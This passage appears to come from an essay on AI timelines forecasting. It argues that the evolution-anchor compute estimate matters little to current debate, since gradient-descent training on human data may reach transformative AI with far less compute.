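Alexander's retrospective inadvertently shows how little the evolution anchor matters to the current debate. It gives the anchor as 10^45 FLOP, 10,000 times Cotra's figure, but no part of its argument depends on the difference.

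This indifference comes mostly from the success of another method, in which companies train models by gradient descent on text and other data that people have produced. The data contain knowledge that people built up with brains that had already evolved, so training doesn't need to repeat the evolution of those brains. If this kind of training leads to transformative AI at 10^28 or 10^30 FLOP, nobody will need to rerun evolution, and the date will be the same whether the ceiling is 10^31, 10^41 or 10^55 FLOP.

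But if gradient descent succeeded with little compute, that wouldn't show how many genomes evolution tested, or whether neural computation is a good measure of evolution's effort. The result would be equally compatible with all the totals, because each describes a search that nobody ran. The compute needed for an evolutionary search would matter again if gradient training stalled short of human abilities, or if researchers wanted to evolve minds without any human data. They would then need to know how many candidates to test and for how long, which they couldn't work out from Grok 4's training compute.
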